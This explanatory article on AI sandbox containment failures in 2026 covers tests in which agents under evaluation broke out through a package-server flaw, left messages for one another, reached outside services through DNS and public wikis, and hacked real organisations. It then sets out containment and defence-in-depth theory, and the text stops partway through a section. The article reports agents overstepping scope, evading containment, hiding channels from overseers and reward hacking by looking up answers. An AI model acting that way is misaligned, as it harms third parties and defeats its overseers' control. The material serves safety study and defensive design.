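# Containment failures in AI research systems: what developers did not anticipate, and how layered safeguards work

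## What containment means and why laboratories run models without their usual safeguards

In AI research, containment means keeping a system's effects inside a chosen boundary, whatever the system does. Between July and September 2026, it emerged that models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had crossed such boundaries and entered real organisations' computer systems. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) reported the last of these cases to emerge. Google had confirmed that its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during an exercise against a fictional firm.

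The developers were measuring how well these models could hack, a routine step before release, and nobody had directed the models to attack a real victim. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), laboratories switch off safeguards in such tests to see a model's raw capability. The reason is sound, but the practice relies on the test environment to contain the model.

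### Agents and the machines they work on

An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. A person decides what to do with the text a plain chatbot returns, but with an agent, software runs the text as a command and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. One instruction can lead to a long chain of actions before anyone reads the first one.

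Those actions take place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what they can touch. The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a guide to test software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that examines advanced models, describes this arrangement, in which a control program passes each command the model requests into the sandbox. A sandbox therefore restricts what the model's commands can reach, but not what the model knows or how many approaches it tries.

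AISI distinguishes three axes of isolation. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model's code from escaping to or damaging the physical machine that hosts the sandbox. Network isolation controls which other systems the sandbox can contact, including the internet. An environment can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so readers learn little from being told only that a test ran "in a sandbox".

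The OpenAI environment that failed in July 2026 combined containers, network controls and shared services. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, a walled-off portion of a machine with a command line, a programming language and sometimes a browser. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Agents often need to install software, and OpenAI did not want them contacting public software libraries directly, so it ran an internal package server that fetched and stored copies for them. Some workloads could also view web pages through a central cache. In its first public notice (OpenAI, 2026), the company described package installation as the only network access allowed for the hacking test in question.

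A package server of this kind is a safety measure because it replaces many outside connections with one that the operator controls. But agents can reach it from inside the sandbox, and it has its own link to the outside. Most useful sandboxes have some opening like it. A completely sealed machine would be safer, but many realistic tasks would fail on it for reasons as minor as a missing software library, and AISI notes that evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need.

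### What the tests ask of a model

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. In cybersecurity, this is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, a format borrowed from the training of human specialists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one works. The model receives a fictional scenario and is told that secret data, the flag, is on another machine in the network. It has to break in and retrieve the data by any method it can find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added harder tests. Some evaluators use a whole simulated network, called a "cyber range", instead of a single target.

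Designers fill these exercises with realistic detail because a model's performance against an obviously fake target would reveal little about its performance against a real company. The drawback is that a realistic appearance alone gives the model no evidence that a business is real.

Much then depends on scope, meaning the targets and actions that a task permits, a concept familiar to human testers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines penetration testing as a simulated attack by authorised experts or AI systems. The authorisation separates the exercise from a crime. An agent has to learn its scope from its instructions, which can lack detail. In the Anthropic tests that went wrong, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access and did not limit where it could look for the flag.

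Open-ended tasks also invite reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved in its incident, it found that the great majority of cheating consisted of looking up answers on public websites or in the recorded history of a software project. If the solutions to a test are online, the network boundary is therefore also meant to keep the agent from looking them up, which would be the easiest way to get full marks.

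An agent can leave its scope without cheating, though. Anthropic says its models were mostly attempting the exercise as assigned, but on real machines that they mistook for part of it.

### Why the safeguards come off

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited ones. Evaluators remove it because of a logical limit on what testing can establish. As *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, puts it, the worst behaviour that an assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Write H for the greatest harm a model is capable of, and h₁ to hₙ for the harms that appear in n tests. Then

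max(h₁, …, hₙ) ≤ H

and further tests can raise the left side without ever proving that it has reached the right.

A classifier widens the gap because it lowers the harm that testers observe but leaves H unchanged for anyone who gets around it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites a 2025 competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 successful ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. A low score with the classifier running could mean that the model cannot carry out the attack, or that it can but something stopped it. A developer that mistook the second case for the first would design protections that were too weak.

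Evaluators therefore try to act as a determined attacker would. They switch off classifiers and give the model tools, and some test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. These tests still don't reveal everything an attacker could do, and *Singapore Consensus 2026* holds that no established method can estimate worst-case risk with high confidence.

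In the 2026 cases, "without safeguards" referred to several different set-ups. OpenAI ran models with reduced refusals on hacking requests and without its production classifiers, usual standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions. Anthropic left out classifiers and the usual monitoring for misuse, but its models kept their safety training. AISI had the developers' classifiers disabled and also gave the agents open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. The Claude models that broke into real companies therefore still had their safety training, but it was not enough to prevent the break-ins in those circumstances.

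Customers use the same models with much more protection. OpenAI's commercial service screens requests for dangerous hacking tasks. Its coding product, Codex, includes instructions to stay within bounds and offers a mode in which another model reviews any command that needs elevated permission before it runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that Codex's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the test to less than one per cent of its earlier level. Anthropic likewise concluded that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did, and in a September follow-up described those safeguards as a layer that the incidents had lacked. Both companies were judging their own products after the event, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect, but less reason to doubt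 that the tests were far more exposed than the products.

Leaving the production classifiers on would have defeated the purpose of the hacking test. OpenAI reports that they would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe, so the test would have measured the classifiers instead of the models. Monitoring that alerts a person without blocking anything doesn't affect a model's score unless someone intervenes. Instructions that clearly state which machines are in scope would also interfere little with the measurement. The need to measure maximum capability is therefore a good explanation for the missing classifiers but a rather poor one for thin monitoring and vague instructions.

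Without the classifiers, the test environment has to provide the protection they gave. Anthropic acknowledges that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

### Four ways containment fails

The barriers that contain a model can fail. OpenAI's hacking tests had no direct connection to the internet, but in July 2026 its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the package server and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, published in March, had warned that more advanced agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the environments around them.

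A barrier can also be missing without anyone knowing. In exercises run by Irregular, which builds and runs security tests for AI developers, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the live internet. Anthropic traces its own cases, the earliest from April, to a misunderstanding between the two companies and a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a system open without its operators knowing. Neither company noticed until Anthropic searched its records in July. The models needed no ingenuity to get online because the connection was already open, so stronger barriers elsewhere would have made no difference. Irregular stressed to Semafor that no sandbox escape had occurred.

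Operators sometimes give agents access deliberately and misjudge how the agents will use it. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a simulated attack. In 10 of 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations, to an extent that AISI says it did not anticipate. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems throughout, as designed.

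The remaining route begins with people outside the laboratory, who misuse a system or steal it. Misuse of released products often involves jailbreaking, which Bengio and colleagues define as writing prompts designed to bypass safeguards and produce harmful content. They also list poor cybersecurity as a condition that makes it easier for malicious actors to obtain a system. A classifier is separate from the model it guards, so a thief who copied only the model would leave this protection behind and have something close to what evaluators test.

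These failures call for different remedies, because repairing a flaw does not correct a wrong setting, and checking settings does not help when the operators chose to grant the access. A single incident can also involve more than one kind of failure. Before OpenAI's agents broke out through the package server, other agents had used it to leave messages for one another, with credentials that OpenAI had issued to them for installing software. Those agents used permitted access in a way OpenAI had not expected, without exploiting a flaw.

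### The claim to test

The cases suggest that a safeguard protects against the harms its designers had in mind and that other harms get through. Bengio and colleagues give one reason to expect this. In what they call open-ended domains, where a system may meet a very large set of situations, developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way that someone might use it. An agent that has a command line and can choose how to do its task seems to be in such a domain, even when its only user is the laboratory that built it.

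A developer can foresee a containment failure without adequately guarding against the way it happens. OpenAI's controls were meant to address unauthorised outbound traffic, among other dangers. The company had foreseen that an agent might reach places it should not, but had not adequately provided for an attack on the service that was supposed to make outside connections unnecessary. AISI, by contrast, had weighed the risk of open internet access for earlier models and judged it acceptable. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

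Another, less forgiving explanation is that evaluators neglected known precautions. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that making sure models cannot get online during a test is a matter of "basic control measures." Matt Fredrikson, who heads the testing firm Gray Swan, suspected that evaluators could follow every best practice and still need new ones. Mittelsteadt's view is more convincing for the tests that Irregular ran, because an open connection is a familiar danger and a check before the exercise could have found it. Fredrikson's view better fits the case of OpenAI's package server, because the software's own maker did not know about the flaw.

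## Theory: why a safeguard protects only against what its designers foresaw

Mittelsteadt and Fredrikson disagree about how much the evaluators should have known, but both treat a safeguard as a defence against particular dangers. Security engineers record those dangers in a threat model, which lists the actors, abilities and actions that a safeguard has to withstand. The threat model for a bicycle lock might include a passer-by with bolt cutters but leave out a gang with a van. If the gang takes the bicycle, the lock has failed to prevent the theft even though it met its specification.

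### The argument premise by premise

Any claim that a system is safe depends on conditions, whether or not anyone states them. "This sandbox keeps the agent off the internet" is true provided that the network settings are what the operators think they are, that the package server has no exploitable flaw, that nobody has left a password where the agent can find it, and so on. Write A for the set of situations in which all these assumptions hold. The claim is then:

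for every situation s in A, no harm occurs in s.

It does not cover situations outside A.

The second premise is that testing mostly stays inside A. Testers run the situations they think of, and they tend to share the designers' assumptions. Someone who believes a sandbox is offline will not test how the agent behaves when the sandbox is online. Random testing and hired attackers do turn up situations nobody had listed, and the designers can then deal with those. But however many tests a system passes within A, the designers learn nothing from them about situations outside A.

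The third premise is that some opponents and some optimisers look for situations outside A, because that is where they can get what the safeguard denies them. If they find one, the developer is relying on the safeguard with no reason to expect it to hold.

This conclusion is about assurance and does not imply that harm will occur, because a safeguard can be stronger than its designers knew. The argument is also weak without the third premise. If nothing searched for the situations outside A, they might be so rare that a sensible developer could ignore them.

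### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose that situations arise by chance, and that one outside A comes up with probability ε. If the safety claim is true, no harm occurs inside A, so

P(harm) ≤ ε.

Showing that ε is one in a million is useful even if the engineer doesn't know which situations are dangerous. But the bound holds only while situations arise by chance. If someone chooses the situation, the risk depends on the worst outcome they can bring about, and they need only one harmful situation, however rarely it would arise by chance.

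Safety engineering usually deals with accidents, such as a worn part or a tired operator, while security engineering deals with people who cause failures on purpose. Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, two Cambridge computer scientists, named the second problem in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), a paper about the protocols that computers use to identify one another over a network that an enemy may control. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts Satan's computer with "Murphy's computer", on which a program has to keep working despite random errors and mistakes. A program that works on Murphy's computer can still fail on Satan's, where the errors come at the worst time and in the worst combination.

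Schneier (2008) writes in *The Security Mindset* that most engineers do not naturally think about how a system could be made to do something its designers did not intend. He describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card in place of the ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed the ants there. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. Its designers had pictured a customer who wanted ants, and the procedure works well for that customer.

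*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply from CITP, a Princeton research centre, considers what harm a few ants could do. Perhaps they could do very little, but anyone who notices the loophole has learned that the company acts on an address without checking who supplied it, and the company may send other things besides ants.

In comments on Schneier's essay, several readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly study unintelligent failures, such as a force greater than a building was designed to withstand, while security specialists study failures that an intelligent opponent deliberately causes. Cahalan added that natural failures are often far more likely than malicious ones. The 2026 cases bear this out. The open connection in Irregular's tests was an ordinary mistake, of a kind that can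 remain in a system for years without consequence. It mattered because the system contained agents looking for a way to complete a task.

Those agents' actions were not random errors, and there is little reason to call the agents enemies. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior" for unsanctioned actions like the ones in AISI's tests, presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. The third premise requires only that the agent search, with or without malice.

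Training adds a search of its own. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, a 2026 interview, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team that tests the hacking abilities of Meta's most advanced models, explains that developers run thousands of copies of a model in parallel on a set of tasks and then adjust the model towards whatever the successful copies did. Suppose that each attempt has a small chance p of hitting on a route outside A. Over n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

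1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 300,000 attempts have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. These numbers are illustrative. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, which lowers the chance of at least one success, but training raises it by reinforcing whatever worked.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the incidents on his blog, concludes that the best models, without guardrails, will find an exploit if one exists. This claim is probably too strong, since nobody can count the flaws that agents have missed, but it is a much safer planning assumption than the opposite.

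### The confinement problem

Some of what lies outside A is hard to foresee because nobody thinks of it as a way out. In his classic paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong answers, the customer at least has those answers as evidence, but a leak will generally leave no sign.

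The confinement problem is how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. Lampson wanted a solution that would work for any program, however it was written, even if confinement stopped some programs from working properly. Containing an AI agent is a broader aim, because it means preventing damage as well as leaks, but it must also work for any program.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program can save the data in a file that its owner can read, or send the owner a message. In others, the program uses something that exists for a different purpose. The owner has to see the bill for the service, so the program can encode data in the amount. It can also vary its load on the machine, and a second program can detect the signal in the machine's performance. That channel may be very slow, but Lampson noted that it can be made reliable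 as long as the load has any effect on performance.

In each case two programs share a resource, and one can change the resource's state in a way the other can detect. If the second program can tell N states apart, each use of the resource can carry up to log₂ N bits. A bill with 1,024 possible amounts can therefore carry up to ten bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

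He called channels that nobody intended to carry information "covert". According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so an inspector who looks only for bugs can approve a system that leaks information.

Lampson's rule of total isolation, which forbids a program to call any other program, was enough to confine any program. He thought it quite impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He proposed instead that a confined program could call others if they were also confined or if the customer trusted them. The trusted programs would have to block every channel that could leak information, so somebody would first have to list the channels. Lampson conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system,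 and for the sake of argument he treated his own examples as a complete list. His solution therefore depends on the assumption that its designer has thought of every channel.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, notes that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent that had reached a remote chatbot through the domain name system, the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses. Looking up an address is so routine that people easily forget it sends data out and brings data back.

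### When the message is an instruction

Lampson was worried about data getting out, while Green's main concern is what happens when one agent reads what another has written. An ordinary program usually stores or ignores stray text, but a language model also receives its instructions as text and may act on what it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model will read in the course of its work.

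In a passage that Willison quotes, Green stresses that the messages OpenAI's separately sandboxed agents left on the package server changed what the recipients did. He sees in this the two halves of a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that will carry the message to the next one. He argues that both would still be present if the package server were replaced with email, Slack or shared documents, and the test agents with personal assistants working for different people.

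How far such a worm would spread depends on c, the number of other agents that read what one hijacked agent writes, and q, the chance that a reader obeys the message and passes it on. Each hijacked agent hijacks c × q others on average, and the outbreak grows if this product is above one. With 50 readers per agent, it grows if q is above two per cent. A sandbox around each agent changes c and q little, because the messages travel by routes that the owners want open.

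The evidence for this argument is still incomplete. According to Green, OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but at the end of September he knew of no case outside the laboratory. The agents that used the package server were also working on similar tasks for one developer, so they had more use for each other's messages than strangers' assistants would have. The package server case does show that isolating agents individually does not isolate them from one another if they can all write to a shared service.

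Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto led a team that built a prototype AI worm for breaking into devices. In an interview in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), he says that a traditional worm relied on a fixed set of weaknesses, so repairing those stopped it. An AI-driven worm can choose a weakness to suit each device, such as a reused password or a badly configured database. To stop it by repairing weaknesses, a defender has to anticipate all of them.

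### Design rules that need less foresight

Designers who cannot foresee every danger can still build a system so that the dangers they miss do less harm. The best-known rules for this come from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko's university lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reprint the pages that contain them.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that security is difficult because it is a negative requirement. One demonstration can show that a system does something, but showing that it prevents every unauthorised action requires ruling out every possible route. They reported that in penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems, users had always been able to obtain information they were not authorised to see. Everyday use would not have revealed the weaknesses, because ordinary users do not try improper routes.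 They therefore wanted protective mechanisms small and simple enough for a person to inspect line by line.

Three of their other rules matter most for containment. The first is default deny, which means the system refuses access unless a rule explicitly grants it. They called this "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which never admits anyone from outside and lets people out only in an emergency.

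Under least privilege, every program and user has only the powers that the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Those powers grow with the job, so a developer can follow the rule and still end up with a very powerful agent. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It also says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

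Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, maintenance and recovery, when people are inclined to make exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

Another rule from the same list, "least common mechanism", applies directly to Lampson's problem. Wagner's *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describes it as minimising the subsystems that users share or rely on together. Designers who follow this rule remove channels without having to discover them first. For example, two agents with separate package servers cannot leave each other messages on a shared one, even if no designer thought of that possibility.

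### A site that nobody thought of

Consider a test in which an agent may install software but must not look up the answers. One designer writes a list F of forbidden sites, containing every site known to hold the answers. Another writes a list P of permitted sites, containing only the internal package server. When the agent requests site x:

- the first system allows the request if x is not in F;
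- the second system allows the request if x is in P.

Suppose the agent tries to reach a disused public wiki that neither designer has heard of. The wiki is on neither list, so the first system lets the agent through and the second stops it. The second designer did not have to think about wikis. Agents do find such sites in practice. Willison describes OpenAI agents on a web research task that found they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there.

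The two lists also differ in how their mistakes come to light.

| The designer's mistake | List of forbidden sites | List of permitted sites |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a harmful site | The agent can reach it, and perhaps nobody notices | The agent cannot reach it |
| Overlooks a site the task needs | The agent can reach it | The task fails, and someone asks why |
| Considers a harmful site and judges it safe | The agent can reach it | The agent can reach it |

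Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a faulty mechanism that grants permissions tends to refuse legitimate access, and people soon complain, whereas a faulty mechanism that denies access only in listed cases tends to allow access it should block, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The second row of the table shows the drawback of the permitted list. Each failed task puts pressure on the operators to add an entry, and each new entry is another chance to make the mistake in the third row, which default deny does not prevent.

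### What AI researchers added

Writers on advanced AI discussed confinement well before capable agents existed. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its operators could block every other channel, but blocking the answers would make the oracle useless. A person has to read those answers, and a sufficiently capable oracle might persuade that person to do something unwise. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

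In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy warned that testing a highly capable AI might be unsafe, since the system could have an incentive to tamper with its test environment. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) described how researchers might build sandboxing software to guard against information leaks, manipulation of people, and cyberattacks from inside the container, a threat model that fits the tests of 2026 well.

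A more sweeping claim came from Alfonseca, Cebrian, Fernández Anta and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). They argued from the theory of computation that perfect containment is impossible. Suppose there were a checking procedure that took any program and any input, always finished, and correctly reported whether running the program would harm people. Now take any program T with an input I, and build a new program H. It first runs T on I, in a simulation that cannot hurt anyone. If T finishes, H then does something harmful. So

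H causes harm if and only if T halts on I.

The checker's output for H would therefore also show whether T halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it applies only to a checker that must judge every possible program correctly. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a single digit and stops. The proof also does not apply to a checker that may reject any program it cannot verify as harmless. Default deny is a crude version of such a checker. A checker of this kind would reject H and many harmless programs, but it need never let a harmful one through.

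Containment does not have to depend on predicting what a program will do. Operators who put a program on a machine with no outside connections and cut the power after an hour do not need to know whether the program would ever have halted. Undecidability in general does not prevent a particular machine from being properly sealed. Engineers have proved that certain small operating-system kernels meet their specifications, although these proofs assume, for instance, that the hardware behaves as described.

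The theorem matters more when people use a contained system's output. Before they run its code or follow its advice, somebody has to judge whether the code or advice is harmful, and no general method will always judge correctly. This is a mathematical form of the difficulty with the oracle.

### Does anyone have to foresee everything?

The main objection to the argument is that it sets an impossible standard. No designer can foresee everything, so if a safeguard protects only against what its designers foresaw, every safeguard is inadequate and the observation is of little use.

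Some specialists say the breaches were foreseeable. In an interview in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that people in security and AI safety had known such breaches were possible. His group had published a paper on making sandbox escapes harder the year before, when some people still dismissed the danger as science fiction. Saxe is harsher in ChinaTalk, saying that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures. Both spoke after the event, when it is easy to claim foresight, but the containment papers of 2016 and 2017 support them. However, published warnings don't protect a particular system until a designer includes the danger in its threat model. Designers may also know that agents could attack their containers without knowing which component will fail.

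Default deny answers the objection better because designers only have to decide what the task needs, which is a much shorter list than every danger they might have to foresee. Papernot's first recommendation in The Standard applies the same principle to whole models. It says developers should first test models disconnected from the internet and learn how they behave before giving them access to anything. On this view, designers can reduce the problem described in the title of *Programming Satan's Computer* by giving the adversary less to work with.

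The reply is largely right, but it assumes that agents will use the permitted routes only as the designers intended. They may not, even when every component works. The package server was meant to deliver software, but it could also hold messages. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, separates whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. It discusses an agent whose permissions limited which part of a gym's booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI proposes tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource, and letting authority only narrow when one agent delegates to another. This applies least privilege within the permitted route, and it again requires some foresight about what people and agents might do there.

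The software that enforces the boundary may also have flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a finding that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer that many operators use as a sandbox, can no longer contain an agent skilled at hacking.

A permitted route can be flawed in the same way, as OpenAI's package server was. Default deny helps considerably because the designer has to examine one program instead of the entire internet, but a flaw in that program can reopen access to everything else.

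## Theory: how layers of protection multiply, and how they fail together

A designer who cannot rule out a flaw in one safeguard can put another behind it. With this approach, called defence in depth, harm can occur only if all the safeguards fail. The term comes from warfare, where an army sets up several lines, one behind another, instead of putting all its troops at the front. An attacker who breaks through the first line still has to fight through the rest.

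### The five levels of nuclear safety

Defence in depth entered nuclear safety in the 1960s and early 1970s, according to *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, 2017). Engineers placed physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. A water-cooled reactor typically has four, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (INSAG-10, 1996): the fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the sealed circuit that holds the coolant, and the containment system. Because an accident could damage these barriers, engineers added equipment and procedures to protect them.

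Early versions of defence in depth had three levels of protection. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, engineers extended the concept to severe accidents and to emergencies beyond the plant. *Assessment of Defence in Depth* (Yllera, 2017) traces the five-level version to a 1988 IAEA publication. The table lists the levels as INSAG-10 defines them, with a possible counterpart to each in an AI test environment.

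| Level | Objective in a reactor | Possible counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | Avoid abnormal operation and failures | A clear scope, default deny, and a check of the network settings before the run |
| 2. Detection | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Alerts on unexpected commands or outbound traffic |
| 3. Interruption | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Software that cuts the connection and stops the run |
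| 4. Limiting damage | Control severe conditions and reduce their consequences | Separate networks, and short-lived passwords that open very little |
| 5. Emergency response | Reduce the harm from a release outside the plant | Warning affected organisations, cancelling stolen passwords and preserving records |

The first three levels deal with accidents the designers anticipated. Level 4 covers conditions that the original design did not explicitly address, and level 5 applies when the other four have failed. These last two levels exist because some situations will fall outside A, the set of situations where the designers' assumptions hold. Similarly, a password that opens only one service limits the damage whether an agent got out through a software flaw, a wrong setting or something nobody has thought of.

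The IAEA does not accept level 4 (severe accident management) as an excuse for poor design at the earlier levels, or the presence of several safeguards as a reason to run a plant without one of them. Evaluators deliberately run a model without one of its safeguards when they switch off its classifiers. The nearest nuclear equivalent is probably a reactor shut down for maintenance, with some safety systems out of service. For a long time, engineers studied shutdown conditions less methodically than full-power operation. Some risk studies that did include them found that shutdown's contribution to the frequency of core damage was of the same order as that of operation.

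Most severe reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore what has failed. But an AI agent can issue its next command within seconds, so interruption at level 3 has to be largely automatic.

### What independence is worth

The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Each slice has holes that keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

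Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, operators switched off one safety system after another. Others come from latent conditions, such as an unreliable alarm or a design fault, which can lie dormant for years. The open connection in Irregular's tests was a latent condition. Reason argues that people can find and repair such conditions before an accident, but the exact form of an active failure is often hard to predict.

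Suppose that a test has three layers of protection, and each fails in 1 dangerous situation out of 100. If the failures are independent, so that the failure of one layer makes no other failure more likely, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 in 1,000,000. The rates here and in the calculations below are illustrative.

Layers also make safety easier to measure. About 300 trials without a failure can show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a layer fails less than once in 100 trials. Showing directly that a single safeguard fails less than once in a million would take about 3 million trials. The IAEA similarly notes that a reactor with several independent levels of protection needs only moderate reliability from each component, which engineers can check against past experience.

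The small combined failure rate is justified only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at very low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. An engineer who multiplies three measured rates because the combined rate is impractical to measure may therefore be relying on independence, which is also impractical to measure.

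### One cause, several failures

A common-cause failure is one event or mistaken assumption that defeats several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started. A tsunami then flooded most of the generators or the electrical equipment they needed. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted. The plant had several generators so that it could withstand the breakdown of any one, but the flood disabled nearly all of them together. One generator at the sixth reactor, cooled by air instead of seawater, kept working.

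Fifteen years earlier, the IAEA had warned in INSAG-10 that a fire, flood or earthquake could impair several levels of defence at once, perhaps causing an accident and disabling the equipment for dealing with it. It recommended physical separation, so that one local event cannot reach every copy of a system, and diversity, so that one design fault does not affect them all. Veneau and colleagues, who work for the French power company EDF, conclude that the accident confirmed the merits of defence in depth. EDF operates reactors and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable, because the accident showed that the plant's layers were too alike without showing that layers don't work.

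The beta-factor model is a simple way to put a number on the problem. Let p be the chance that any one layer fails, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause affecting every layer. For three layers, the chance that all fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.009)³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Over 100,000 runs with one dangerous situation each, independent layers would let through 0.1 failures on average, while these would let through 100. The difference comes from a common cause behind only a tenth of each layer's failures.

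The formula also shows why adding layers soon stops helping. If the layers are independent, a fourth one makes a complete failure 100 times less likely. But if β is 0.1, the risk stays at almost exactly 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause defeats the fourth layer too. Halving β would halve the risk, but β is hard to know. IAEA lists common causes and software reliability among the things that are hard to assess with probabilistic methods.

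### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Spare machines are useful partly because their parts wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, and a copy of a program contains the same faults as the original. N-version programming tries to avoid shared faults by having several people write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer.

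Multi-version programming assumes that people who work separately make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

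Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on more than 99 per cent of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the 127 or so that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Eight versions failed at once on two inputs. The statistical test produced a score of 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

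Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is not always true at limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The joint failures involved versions from both universities. The version by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

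Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several former students criticized the experiment. They called the programming process casual and the 200 tests inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own earlier study, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed from six versions before acceptance.

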